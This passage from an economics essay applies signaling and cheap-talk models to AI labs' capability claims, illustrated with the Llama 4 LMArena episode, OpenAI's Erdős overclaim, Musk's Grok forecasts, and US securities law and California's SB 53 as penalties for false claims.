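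Outside researchers noticed within days that the model Meta had submitted to LMArena differed from the one it released. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to appeal to voters. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Exposure was quick because the claim included a number and the released model's weights were public. Meta's wording was literally accurate, but people judged it by the impression it gave. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had fudged the results a little and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had left the company and disagreed with its direction, so he wasn't a neutral witness. Meta reorganized its AI work in the summer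 of 2025 and spent heavily on new researchers. It is hard to say how much the leaderboard entry contributed to those changes, because the models themselves had also disappointed many developers.

Zuckerberg's remark about glimpses of self-improving AI came less than four months after Meta released Llama 4. Rivals who remembered the dispute over Maverick's leaderboard ranking had reason to discount the remark, and no outsider could test it as LMArena had tested Maverick.

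### OpenAI and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website that lists which of them are open. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, passed this on as solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom replied that this was a "dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published.

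Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Weil's post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologized. Hassabis called the episode embarrassing. Olson (2025) cited it in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* as evidence that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was looking less clear, so the damage went beyond mathematics. The mistake looks more like carelessness than a planned lie, since the wording grew stronger as people repeated it. Listeners punished it anyway, which gives a lab a reason to check its staff's claims before they post them.

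OpenAI handled its next big claim about an Erdős problem differently. On 20 May 2026, it announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026). Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the company had asked outside mathematicians, including Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, to verify the proof. A companion paper placed the result in a different class from the easier Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier in the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

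Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* covered the new result, but it also retold the 2025 episode and judged that OpenAI appeared to have been more careful this time. The false claim was still being reported seven months later under Weil's name, though the magazine described him as a former vice president. This did little to stop people from accepting the new result, because mathematicians could read the proof and didn't need to trust OpenAI. A bad record harms a lab more when nobody can check its next claim.

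### Musk on Grok 4.8 and Grok 5

On 10 November 2026, Musk wrote on X that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, would not be as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). His statement resembles the behaviour that Choi and colleagues' vaporware model predicts for a firm above the cutoff, which admits that its current product is weak and expects a better one soon. On that reading, the admission should make rivals take the forecast for Grok 5 more seriously.

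There are two reasons to give Musk less credit for the admission. Anyone would be able to compare Grok 4.8 with Opus 5.5 soon after Grok 4.8 was released, so a boast would have helped him only briefly. Listeners also learned little from the admission. In September, Musk had said that Grok 4.7 was about as good as Opus 5.0 and that it might take until Grok 4.9 to match OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable, so those who believed him already expected Grok 4.8 to trail the leaders.

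His record on Grok 5 is poor. In August 2025 he said it would be out before the end of that year. The new forecast is at least easier to check than his remark about artificial general intelligence, because it names a rival model and a period that ends around 10 February 2027. That rival is a model Anthropic already sells, so Grok 5 could meet the forecast and still be behind whatever Anthropic has by then.

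## When a costly action separates strong competitors from weak ones

In February 2027, listeners can judge Musk's forecast for Grok 5, but labs often want to be believed sooner, and a new lab has no track record. Job applicants have the same problem, because they look for work too rarely to build a reputation with employers. Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* that applicants can convince employers of their ability by getting an education, even one that teaches nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get.

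In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less able applicants 1 and the more able ones 1/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less able applicants would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they get no education, while more able applicants spend only 0.75 for the same gain, so they get the 1.5 units. Employers then find that the educated applicants are worth 2 and the others 1, so they have no reason to change what they pay.

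### A demonstration that a weak lab would not copy

Suppose Alpha is either strong or weak, and wants investors, customers and Beta to think it is strong. Alpha gains 6 if they are sure it is strong, 3 if they think the odds are even, and nothing if they are sure it is weak. Alpha can publicly demonstrate its internal model on hard problems. A weak lab can put on a similar demonstration, but it needs more attempts, computing time and behind-the-scenes help from staff, so each unit of demonstration costs a weak lab 3 and a strong lab 1.

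The table shows what each lab ends up with if it demonstrates at a given level and everyone then believes it is strong. A lab that doesn't demonstrate gets 0, because everyone believes it is weak.

| Level of demonstration | Strong lab's payoff | Weak lab's payoff | Which labs would demonstrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | Both |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | Strong only |
| 4 | 2 | −6 | Strong only |
| 6 | 0 | −12 | Strong only |
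| 7 | −1 | −15 | Neither |

Any level from 2 to 6 separates the strong lab from the weak one, if a lab that would only break even follows the pattern in the table. The lowest of these levels, 2, leaves the strong lab with 4.

This works because a weak lab needs a reward of 3 for each extra unit of demonstration, while a strong lab needs only 1, so any increase that is worthwhile for a weak lab is also worthwhile for a strong one. Economists call this condition single crossing, because a curve through all the combinations of demonstration and reward that a weak lab finds equally good crosses any such curve for a strong lab at most once. Kreps and Sobel show that under single crossing a stronger type never sends a lower signal than a weaker one. They also warn that the condition can fail, for example in a model where a firm charges a low price to make a possible competitor think its costs are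 low.

As with the ten-million-dollar press event, Beta would learn nothing from a demonstration that cost a strong lab and a weak lab the same. The costs must differ, but Spence points out that this may not be enough, because the sender also needs a signal of the right size. If Alpha could demonstrate only at level 1 or level 7, a weak lab would copy the level 1 demonstration, and a strong lab wouldn't find level 7 worth the cost.

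Whether an action separates strong labs from weak ones depends on what it would cost a weak lab to imitate. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Signalling*, notes that a signal can cost a strong sender nothing, or even earn it money, and still separate it from weak ones. If a level 2 demonstration were free for a strong lab but still cost a weak lab 6, the strong lab would keep the full 6 and Beta would learn just as much. The amount a lab visibly spends is therefore a poor guide to how much its action proves.

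The required level also rises with the value of being thought strong. If that value becomes 12, a weak lab would gain 6 by copying a level 2 demonstration, so the strong lab has to go to level 4. If no lab can give a demonstration above level 3, no demonstration will separate the labs once being thought strong is worth more than 9. A demonstration that convinced rivals last year may therefore not convince them after being thought strong has become more valuable.

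### How much signaling wastes

The strong lab in the example spends 2 to prove something that was already true, which leaves it with 4, while a weak lab gets 0. If no lab could demonstrate its strength, everyone would judge Alpha by the share of labs they thought were strong, *p*, and Alpha would get 6*p* whether it was strong or weak. A strong lab would therefore do better without signaling when *p* is above two thirds. At 80%, for example, both kinds of lab would get 4.8. But when labs can signal, a strong lab can't gain by stopping on its own, because everyone would take it for weak.

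Spence showed that, in general, strong types can gain from signaling only if the share of weak types exceeds the strong type's cost per unit of signal divided by the weak type's. Here that ratio is one third, so strong types can gain only if more than a third of competitors are weak.

The share of the prize that the strong lab spends is also one third. That share stays the same when being thought strong is worth 12, since the lab then spends 4. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, prove a similar result for types on a continuous scale. In a standard class of models, raising the stakes or making the signal harder to send doesn't change the share of the benefit that a sender wastes. When the signal is harder to send, senders do less of it, but each unit costs them more, and the two effects cancel out.

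To see how this works on the scale from 0 to 1, suppose that being thought to have progress *t* is worth *t* to Alpha, and that a demonstration of size *a* costs it *a* divided by its true progress. For a lab at *t* to gain nothing by posing as a slightly stronger one, the required demonstration must grow at rate *t*. It is therefore *t*²/2, and costs the lab *t*/2, exactly half of what it gains. More generally, Frankel and Kartik find that the wasted share is

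*β*/(*β* + *σ*),

where *β* is the percentage by which the reward rises when perceived progress rises by 1%, and *σ* is the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when true progress rises by 1%. In the example both are 1. If *σ* were 2, so that progress made signaling cheaper more quickly, the lab would waste only a third.

Competition increases the waste. Frankel and Kartik also study *N* candidates who signal to win a single prize. When all types are equally likely and *σ* is 1, the candidates waste (*N* − 1)/*N* of the benefit, which is half with two candidates and 80% with five. If only the lab that looks strongest wins a government contract, the competing labs could spend most of the contract's value on looking strong.

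### Why several outcomes are possible

Alpha's demonstration has to match what its audience expects. If everyone thinks only labs that demonstrate at level 4 or above are strong, a strong lab has to demonstrate at level 4, even though level 2 would be enough to deter a weak lab from imitating it. Nobody sees evidence against this belief, because all strong labs demonstrate at level 4 and weak labs don't demonstrate at all.

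Pooling is also possible. If everyone thinks a demonstration proves nothing, no lab will run one, and no one will find out whether that belief is right. Labs can even pool on a wasteful demonstration. Suppose half of labs are strong and everyone assumes a lab is weak if it doesn't demonstrate at level 0.5. Looking average is worth 3 more than looking weak, and the demonstration costs a strong lab 0.5 and a weak lab 1.5, so both demonstrate. Their audience learns nothing, but a lab that stopped would lose the 3. Spence thought that some job requirements might persist in this way.

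Economists often choose among these outcomes with the intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps set out in 1987. Under this criterion, the audience rules out any type that could not gain from an unexpected action. Suppose strong labs normally demonstrate at level 4 and one lab stops at 2.1. A weak lab would never do this, because it would spend 6.3 to gain at most 6, so the audience should conclude that the lab is strong. Strong labs can then reduce their demonstrations to level 2, the lowest level that separates them from weak labs.

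The criterion also rules out pooling, in which strong and weak labs act alike. If half of labs are strong and none demonstrates, each gets 3. A strong lab that demonstrated at level 1.5 and convinced everyone it was strong would get 4.5, while a weak lab that did the same would get at most 1.5. Only a strong lab could gain from demonstrating at that level, so the audience should again conclude that a lab that does so is strong. Strong labs would then choose to demonstrate, and the pooling would end.

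This reasoning is less convincing when almost all labs are strong. If 99% are strong, each lab gets a payoff of 5.94 without signaling. A strong lab could set itself apart with a very small demonstration, but everyone would then assume the remaining labs were weak. Weak labs would copy the demonstration, and strong labs would have to raise theirs until they were back at level 2 with a payoff of 4. A tiny share of weak types can thus impose the full cost of signaling on strong ones, which Kreps and Sobel describe as perhaps the least appealing feature of the theory. A rival test, undefeated equilibrium, keeps the pooling outcome when strong types prefer it.

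Perri (2014), in *Reconsidering Spence*, used both tests to ask whether education is worth its cost if its only benefit is helping employers put people in the right jobs. When able people are rare, they signal, and the better matching is worth the cost. When they are somewhat more common, they still signal, but the cost exceeds the benefit. When they are very common, nobody signals.

The same pattern can appear with Alpha and Beta. Suppose Beta loses 4 if it treats a strong lab as weak or a weak lab as strong, and 4 times the square of the error if it makes a smaller one. Without signaling, Beta loses 4*p*(1 − *p*) on average. Signaling removes that loss but makes labs lose 2*p* on average.

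| Share of labs that are strong | Beta's gain from signaling | Average cost to labs | Strong lab's payoff with signaling | Strong lab's payoff without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.60 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 0.96 | 1.20 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.60 | 4 | 4.8 |

At 60%, strong labs would still rather signal, although together the labs lose more than Beta gains.

### Burned money

A signal that costs every lab the same can still work if strong labs gain more from being believed. Suppose being thought strong is worth 6 to a strong lab, which can turn new funding into a product, but only 2 to a weak lab, which can't. A strong lab that publicly wastes 3 on a press event comes out 3 ahead, while a weak lab that did the same would lose 1. Economists call a cost like this burned money. It shows only how much the lab expects to gain, and doesn't directly demonstrate the lab's abilities.

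*Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) lets Alpha burn money in the Crawford–Sobel model, where Alpha wants Beta's effort to exceed Alpha's progress by a small amount *b*. Alpha can then reveal its exact progress, which it could never do with words alone. If Alpha exaggerates by a very small amount, it gains about 2*b* times that amount from Beta's stronger response. The gain disappears if Alpha must also burn 2*b* more for each additional unit of progress it claims, so Alpha burns 2*bt* when its progress is *t*.

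With a bias of 0.05, a lab at 0.40 burns 0.04. It could get exactly the response it wants by passing for a lab at 0.45, but it would have to burn another 0.005, and the better response is worth only 0.0025.

| How Alpha communicates when its bias is 0.05 | Beta's average loss | Alpha's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| It babbles | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| It makes one of three vague claims | 0.016 | 0.018 |
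| It burns money to reveal its exact progress | 0 | 0.053 |

Beta does best when Alpha burns money to reveal everything, but Alpha would rather be vague. Karamychev and Visser (2011), in *An Optimal Signaling Equilibrium*, prove that full revelation through burning money is never the sender's best equilibrium. The best one often uses words alone. When it does include burning money, only labs in the second-lowest range burn any, which evens out the ranges or makes room for another.

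People also seem to prefer words to costly signals. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Money talks?*, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let senders send a free message, burn money, or do both. Senders relied mostly on free messages. As their interests moved further from the receivers', senders with high numbers began to burn money to support their exaggerated claims. They burned much less than full separation requires, but receivers still found them more credible.

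Burning money can't separate the types of Alpha in the benchmark case, where they all gain equally from a higher estimate, because the others would burn any amount that one type would. The sender also needs enough money to burn. *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2006) corrects an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem but confirms that a sender with no budget limit can reveal everything. As the sender's budget shrinks toward zero, the possible outcomes approach those of cheap talk, so a strong lab with very little cash has to rely almost entirely on its word.

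### When the signal reveals wealth

So far a lab's costs have depended only on how strong it is, but in practice they also depend on how much money it has. A poor lab may have to borrow on bad terms to pay for a demonstration, or take computing power away from its customers. Suppose this makes every demonstration four times as costly for a poor lab, and outsiders can't tell which labs are rich. Suppose also that the only demonstration available is at level 1, and that rich labs are more often strong.

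| Lab | Share of all labs | Cost of the demonstration | What the lab does | Chance it is strong, as others see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and strong | 40% | 1 | Demonstrates | 80% |
| Rich and weak | 10% | 3 | Demonstrates | 80% |
| Poor and strong | 10% | 4 | Nothing | 20% |
| Poor and weak | 40% | 12 | Nothing | 20% |

Moving from 20% to 80% is worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 to any lab. That covers the rich weak lab's costs but not the poor strong lab's, so Beta overrates the weak lab and underrates the strong one. Beta learns only which lab is richer from the costly action.

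A larger demonstration, at level 2, would make the rich weak lab drop out, so any lab that demonstrated would have to be strong. But it would cost the poor strong lab 8, which is more than that lab could gain. No other level would help the poor strong lab either. Each unit costs it 4 and costs the rich weak lab only 3, so the rich weak lab would pay for any demonstration that the poor strong lab would pay for. Single crossing fails because the signal is no longer always cheaper for a stronger lab.

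Esteban and Ray, in *Inequality, Lobbying, and Resource Allocation*, found the same confusion in lobbying. An honest government wants to give a limited number of permits to the most productive businesses, but it can't observe productivity or wealth. More productive businesses gain more from a permit, and wealthier ones find lobbying cheaper. In equilibrium, every business whose productivity exceeds its cost of lobbying pays the same amount and gets a permit. Some wealthy, unproductive businesses therefore get permits that should have gone to poorer, more productive ones.

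Esteban and Ray assume that wealth is unrelated to productivity, arguing that past success may be a poor guide to current productivity in a fast-changing economy. The same could be true in AI, where a lab's money may come from an earlier model or from a parent company's other products. They find that making everyone richer in the same proportion never worsens the government's choices. A large enough move toward equal wealth improves those choices, but a small one can make them worse because it also changes which other businesses can afford to lobby.

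The confusion can grow with the stakes. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in what they would do naturally and in how easily they can inflate it. As the reward for looking good rises, their actions reveal more about how well they can game the signal and less about what they would do naturally. Adding observers can raise that reward, which makes the actions less informative to those already watching. Beta may therefore learn less from a demonstration that investors and governments also watch than from one staged for Beta alone.

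If Beta knows how rich each lab is, it can correct for wealth by expecting less from a poor lab. In the example, a level 0.5 demonstration would cost a poor strong lab 2 and a poor weak lab 6, which is enough to deter the weak one. A rich lab would still have to reach level 2. Spence uses the term "index" for a visible trait that the sender can't change, and shows that people may read the same signal differently in groups with different indices. A lab's funding can change, but seldom quickly enough to affect how others read its next demonstration. If Beta can't see a lab's finances, it may need another signal that depends on wealth in a different way. In Rasmusen's example of a share issue, a firm needs two signals to reveal two hidden traits.

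### Cheap talk and costly signals compared

A sender can sometimes be believed without a costly signal. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes an applicant named Sally whose employer has a demanding job and an easy one. Suppose Sally would be bored by the easy job if her ability is high and overwhelmed by the demanding one if it is low. Then she can just say how able she is, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, the employer can't learn her ability from what she says, and she can reveal it only through a costly signal.

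A lab that warns a software company about its model's hacking skills may be believed on its word alone. But a lab that wants as much funding as possible, whatever its progress, has to back its claims with an action that a weaker lab wouldn't copy.

| | Cheap talk | Costly signaling |
|---|---|---|
| What the model assumes | Words are free. A stronger Alpha wants a stronger response, and Alpha's bias is small. | The action costs a weak lab more than a strong one, or a strong lab gains more from being believed. |
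| How much Beta can learn | At best, the range in which Alpha's progress lies. Beta may learn nothing. | At best, Alpha's exact progress. If all labs act alike, Beta learns nothing. |
| Who pays | Nobody pays for the message, but both labs lose because it is vague. | Strong labs pay for the signal. Weak labs lose the benefit of the doubt. |
| What breaks it | A large bias, or an Alpha that wants the same response whatever its progress. | Equal costs and gains, hidden differences in wealth, or stakes too high for any available signal. |
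| What Beta should think if Alpha does nothing | It depends on which labs Beta expects to speak. | In a separating equilibrium, Alpha is weak. If wealth is hidden, it may be strong but short of money. |

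## Exaggeration when false claims carry penalties

A lab can sometimes convince its audience without a demonstration, because its claims can carry information if it expects to be penalized for false ones. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) combines cheap talk with costly signaling by adding a penalty to the Crawford–Sobel model that grows with the gap between what Alpha claims and the truth. A high claim then burdens a weak lab more than a strong one, much as a demonstration does.

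The penalty for a false claim could be a fine after an audit, a damaged reputation, the work of faking evidence, or discomfort with lying. For a lab, faking evidence might mean that staff spend weeks looking for test settings that make a model look better.

### How far a lab exaggerates

Suppose Alpha claims that its progress is *m*, when it is really *t*. Alpha still wants Beta's effort *a* to exceed its progress by *b*, but its payoff is now

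−(*a* − *t* − *b*)² − *k*(*m* − *t*)²,

where *k* is the strength of the penalty. A lie twice as large costs four times as much.

Suppose also that every level of progress leads to a different claim, so Beta can work back from the claim to the truth. A lab at *t* might pose as a lab that is further along by a small amount *d*. Beta's response would rise by *d*, which is worth about 2*bd* to Alpha. Alpha's claim would have to rise by *m*′*d*, where *m*′ is the rate at which claims rise with the truth. That would add about 2*k*(*m* − *t*)*m*′*d* to the penalty. If the gain and the cost differed, the lab would do better by posing as slightly more or less advanced than it is. Setting them equal gives

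*m*′ = *b* / (*k*(*m* − *t*)).

So the claim rises with the truth at a rate of *b* divided by the product of *k* and the exaggeration. Exaggeration starts at zero, because a lab with no progress has no weaker lab to set itself apart from and can tell the truth. With a bias *b* of 0.05 and *k* at 0.5, claims rise twice as fast as the truth when the exaggeration is 0.05, so slightly stronger labs exaggerate more. At an exaggeration of 0.1, claims rise at the same rate as the truth and the exaggeration stops growing. In general, it tends towards *b*/*k*.

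| Alpha's progress | What Alpha claims | Beta's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.88 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Beta subtracts the exaggeration, so below 0.88 nobody is fooled. But a lab can't gain by becoming honest on its own. If a lab at 0.40 claimed 0.40, Beta would take it for a lab at 0.30 that was exaggerating as usual. The honest lab would incur no penalty, but it would lose 0.022 from Beta's weak response. By claiming 0.50, it loses only 0.007, including the penalty. Claiming 0.55 would get exactly the response it wants, but the penalty alone would be 0.011.

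Kartik suggests that stock analysts are in a similar position. When an analyst's employer also helps a company sell its shares, the analyst tends to recommend those shares too warmly. The more the analyst's pay and future reputation depend on accuracy, the higher *k* is.

Gullible listeners can restrain a lab in a similar way. Suppose Beta takes claims at face value with probability *q*. If Alpha wants only a limited overreaction, it then has a reason to avoid wild claims, because Beta might believe them. Kartik shows that this works like a penalty with strength *q*/(1 − *q*), so a one-in-three chance of a gullible Beta gives *k* = 0.5. However, the penalty is now smallest for a claim slightly above the truth, since Alpha wants a gullible Beta to overreact a little.

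### Why the strongest labs sound alike

A lab at 0.90 would already have to claim 1.00, the top of the scale, so better labs would have no higher claim to make. Kartik proves that no penalties, however strong, can separate every type when the scale has a top and honest claims are penalized least.

The crowding begins a little earlier, at 0.88. A lab at that level can claim 0.98 and get a response of 0.88, or accept a larger penalty to claim 1.00 and get 0.94. The two options are equally good for it, and every lab above it prefers to claim 1.00. Because those labs all make the same claim, Beta can't tell a lab at 0.89 from one at 0.99, though it can still tell a lab at 0.40 from one at 0.41.

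Even with this crowding, Beta's average loss is only about 0.0001, compared with 0.016 when Alpha makes one of three vague claims without penalty. Alpha's average loss, including penalties, is also lower, at about 0.007, compared with 0.018 for the vague claims and 0.053 for burning money. Alpha incurs a penalty on almost every claim but still benefits, because Beta would learn much less from Alpha's claims if false ones carried no penalty.

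| Strength of penalty, *k* | Usual exaggeration with a bias of 0.05 | Labs that make the highest claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | Above 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.05 | Above 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.01 | Above 0.98 |

As *k* grows, claims approach the truth and the group at the top shrinks. As *k* approaches zero, the group expands downward until it includes every lab, which happens below about *k* = 0.002 when the bias is 0.05. Every lab then claims to be at 1.00, but Alpha can still convey three ranges by wording that claim in three different ways. The outcome is the same as in the earlier cheap talk case, except that the claims are extremely inflated.

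A penalty makes the most difference when Alpha's bias is large. At a bias of 0.5, cheap talk conveys no information. If *k* is also 0.5, labs below about 0.16 reveal themselves, while all the others make the highest claim, and Beta responds to that claim at 0.58. When the bias is large, Beta therefore learns much from boasts only if the penalty is also large, but even a moderate penalty reveals the weakest labs.

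### Vague claims and silence

So far Alpha has had to name an exact figure. Kartik also lets it say nothing, which carries no penalty, or claim only that its progress lies in some range, such as 0.3 to 0.6. A range is a lie only if the truth falls outside it, and the size of the lie can be measured as the distance from the truth to the nearest end of the range. For this extension, Kartik assumes that every lab wants to look as strong as possible.

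In the equilibrium he describes, Beta responds to silence as if Alpha had made no progress, and to a range as if Alpha had claimed only its lowest point. A lab at 0.5 then gains nothing by saying "0.3 to 0.6", because it could truthfully say "0.5" with no greater penalty and get at least as strong a response. Labs therefore make exact claims and exaggerate them as before. If the penalty is close to zero, they all claim the maximum and Beta learns nothing. If it is unlimited, they all tell the truth.

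This depends on Beta being skeptical. In another equilibrium, every lab stays silent and Beta responds at 0.5 to anything it hears. Kartik dismisses this equilibrium because it fails a standard test of what Beta should believe after an unexpected message. In a real race, though, some strong labs want to hide their progress, so Beta can't safely treat every quiet lab as weak.

### "AGI" and "superintelligence"

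If labs' vocabulary forms a scale, "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence" are near the top. The model then predicts that labs of quite different strength will use these words and that rivals will discount them. It also suggests why a strong lab might want a new word. Kartik cites related work showing that if the scale has no upper limit, even a small penalty makes it possible to tell every type apart. But the model covers only a single announcement and doesn't describe how a word becomes less convincing over the years.

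The model also measures each lie against a literal meaning that both sides know. A score on a named test has such a meaning, but "AGI" doesn't, so *k* is close to zero for a claim to have reached AGI, and the group making the highest claim should be large.

The evidence is less developed than the theory. Zuckerberg called his July 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence* although it reported only glimpses of slow self-improvement, and Musk said that Grok 5 would reach AGI. Both fit the prediction. But in January 2025 Altman denied that OpenAI had built AGI and told people to expect less. Labs might also use stronger words because AI systems improved a great deal between early 2025 and late 2026, and even an honest speaker's language would have changed. To show inflation, a study would have to find labs using the same word for models with very different test results, or a lab moving to a stronger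 word without a matching improvement.

### What US securities law punishes

Securities law is one source of *k*. In the United States, Rule 10b-5 forbids false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities if they would matter to a reasonable investor. Investors who sue must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Damages depend largely on how far the share price falls when the truth comes out, so bigger lies tend to bring larger penalties, as in the model.

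The rule can apply to claims that a company makes to its customers. *Beware of Vaporware* (Prentice and Langmore, 1994) describes a case over Apple's Lisa computer and Twiggy disk drive, which the company had promoted in trade show press releases and interviews. In May 1991 a California jury found that overly optimistic statements about the products had misled investors. The verdict would have led to damages of more than $100 million, but the judge set it aside because the jury had held two employees liable while clearing Apple itself. The case later settled for $16 million.

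Courts are much more tolerant of vague praise, which lawyers call puffery. In *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, investors sued Tesla over its statements about its self-driving technology. According to the Daily Journal, the court held that "superhuman" was vague corporate optimism and that projected launch dates were forward-looking statements, which US law often protects. By the same reasoning, "superintelligence" may well be too vague to sue over.

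Measurable claims carry more legal risk than vague praise. The lender Upstart called its AI model a "fairly magical thing" and said it had a significant advantage over models based on FICO credit scores. According to Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies*, a federal court in Ohio treated the first statement as puffery but held that investors could sue over the second. By the same reasoning, a lab takes more legal risk when it says its model beats a named rival than when it calls the model revolutionary.

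Companies also take a risk when they say a product works and it doesn't. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to excuse such a claim as mere hype. A company that makes one to attract investment could be liable for fraud.

It is hard to say how strong the penalty is in practice. The consulting firm CRA (2026) counted 87 securities class actions over AI-related statements between 2021 and the first quarter of 2026. Such cases made up roughly 8% of all securities class actions in 2025, according to Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026). But judges threw out at least part of the case in all nine early rulings on motions to dismiss that the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) examined.

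Regulators began with easier cases. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000 (Carrier Management, 2024). The SEC found that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. That is much easier to prove than that a lab has overstated how close its model is to human ability.

According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the SEC's later cases include civil charges against individual officers, alongside criminal ones. Executives can still face personal charges after they leave a lab, when they may no longer worry about its reputation.

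### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, forbids developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations from making materially false or misleading statements about one subject, catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's control, or carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

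SB 53 prohibits false claims about whether a model could help make a biological weapon, but not about how well it writes software. The ban applies whether the claim exaggerates the danger or understates it. It seems to include claims about internal models, because the law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, not by whether it has been released. Large developers also may not make false statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

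The penalty is small. Only large developers, with revenue above $500 million a year, face fines for false statements. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue. Amendments cut the cap from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Because of the cap, the penalty doesn't keep rising with the size of the lie the way it does in Kartik's model. The amendments also exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes but makes deliberate lies harder to punish.

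| Type of claim | US securities law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague praise, such as "superhuman" | Courts usually excuse it | Covered only if it misleads about catastrophic risk |
| A forecast, such as a launch date | Often protected, especially with clear warnings | Covered only if it misleads about catastrophic risk |
| A measurable advantage over a named alternative | Investors may be able to sue if it is false | Covered only if it misleads about catastrophic risk |
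| A claim that a model could, or could not, help make a biological weapon | Covered if it matters to investors | Covered |
| Silence about an internal model | Usually no penalty unless a filing requires the information | Large developers must report some risks to the state |

### When a lab sells shares to the public

Rule 10b-5 applied to Anthropic even as a private company because it sold shares to investors, but a public offering brings stricter rules and many more people who can sue. Anthropic was already cautious in June 2026, when it gave notice that it had submitted a draft registration statement. It gave no price or number of shares and said that the notice was not an offer to sell securities.

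The SEC declared Anthropic's final registration statement effective on 18 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), and the shares were due to start trading the next day. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue over material errors or omissions in a registration statement without proving that the company intended to deceive them. CRA found that Section 11 claims appear more often in AI-related class actions than in others. Buyers can recover at most the offering price, and Anthropic's offering totaled $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026), so its theoretical exposure is about 81,000 times SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation.

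The stricter standard covers the registration statement, not every interview or blog post. US law also gives listed companies some protection for forecasts that come with proper warnings, but not for those made in an initial public offering. A forecast from Anthropic that names a date may therefore carry less legal risk after the offering than the same forecast did in the prospectus.

Anthropic did make capability claims in the prospectus. According to Nolan, it told investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research. It would have more to lose from a false statement there than from the same remark at a conference. But it gave no figure, and it made the claim while warning about risks. A company is less likely to be sued for overstating a risk than for leaving out one that later causes harm, so the threat of a lawsuit may do little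 to discourage exaggeration in the risk warnings.

Rivals can't apply the same discount to every lab's claims. Ortutay notes that SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, went public in June 2026, while OpenAI doesn't plan to do so until next year. Suppose two labs have the same bias of 0.05 and both claim to be at 0.60, but *k* is 0.5 for the listed lab and 0.25 for the private one. Beta should put the listed lab at 0.50 and the private one at 0.41. But a listing may also increase a lab's bias, because its share price reacts to news every day. If the listing doubled both *b* and *k*, the usual exaggeration would stay the same.

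### Does liability make labs vague?

Companies might respond to liability by replacing precise claims with vague ones instead of telling the truth, and the court decisions give them a reason to be vague. Defense lawyers writing in Law360 think the puffery defense suits statements about AI capabilities particularly well, but warn that it won't protect a statement that combines optimism with hard metrics. A lab following this advice would call its model a leap forward and omit its benchmark scores.

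In Kartik's model, this would gain the lab nothing, because Beta would treat puffery like silence. Real listeners may be less strict. The consulting firm Keystone says that markets tend to discount promotional language and favor statements they can verify, but that companies' statements about AI can change investors' expectations even when very general. To the extent that this happens, a weak lab can profit from safe, vague praise of itself.

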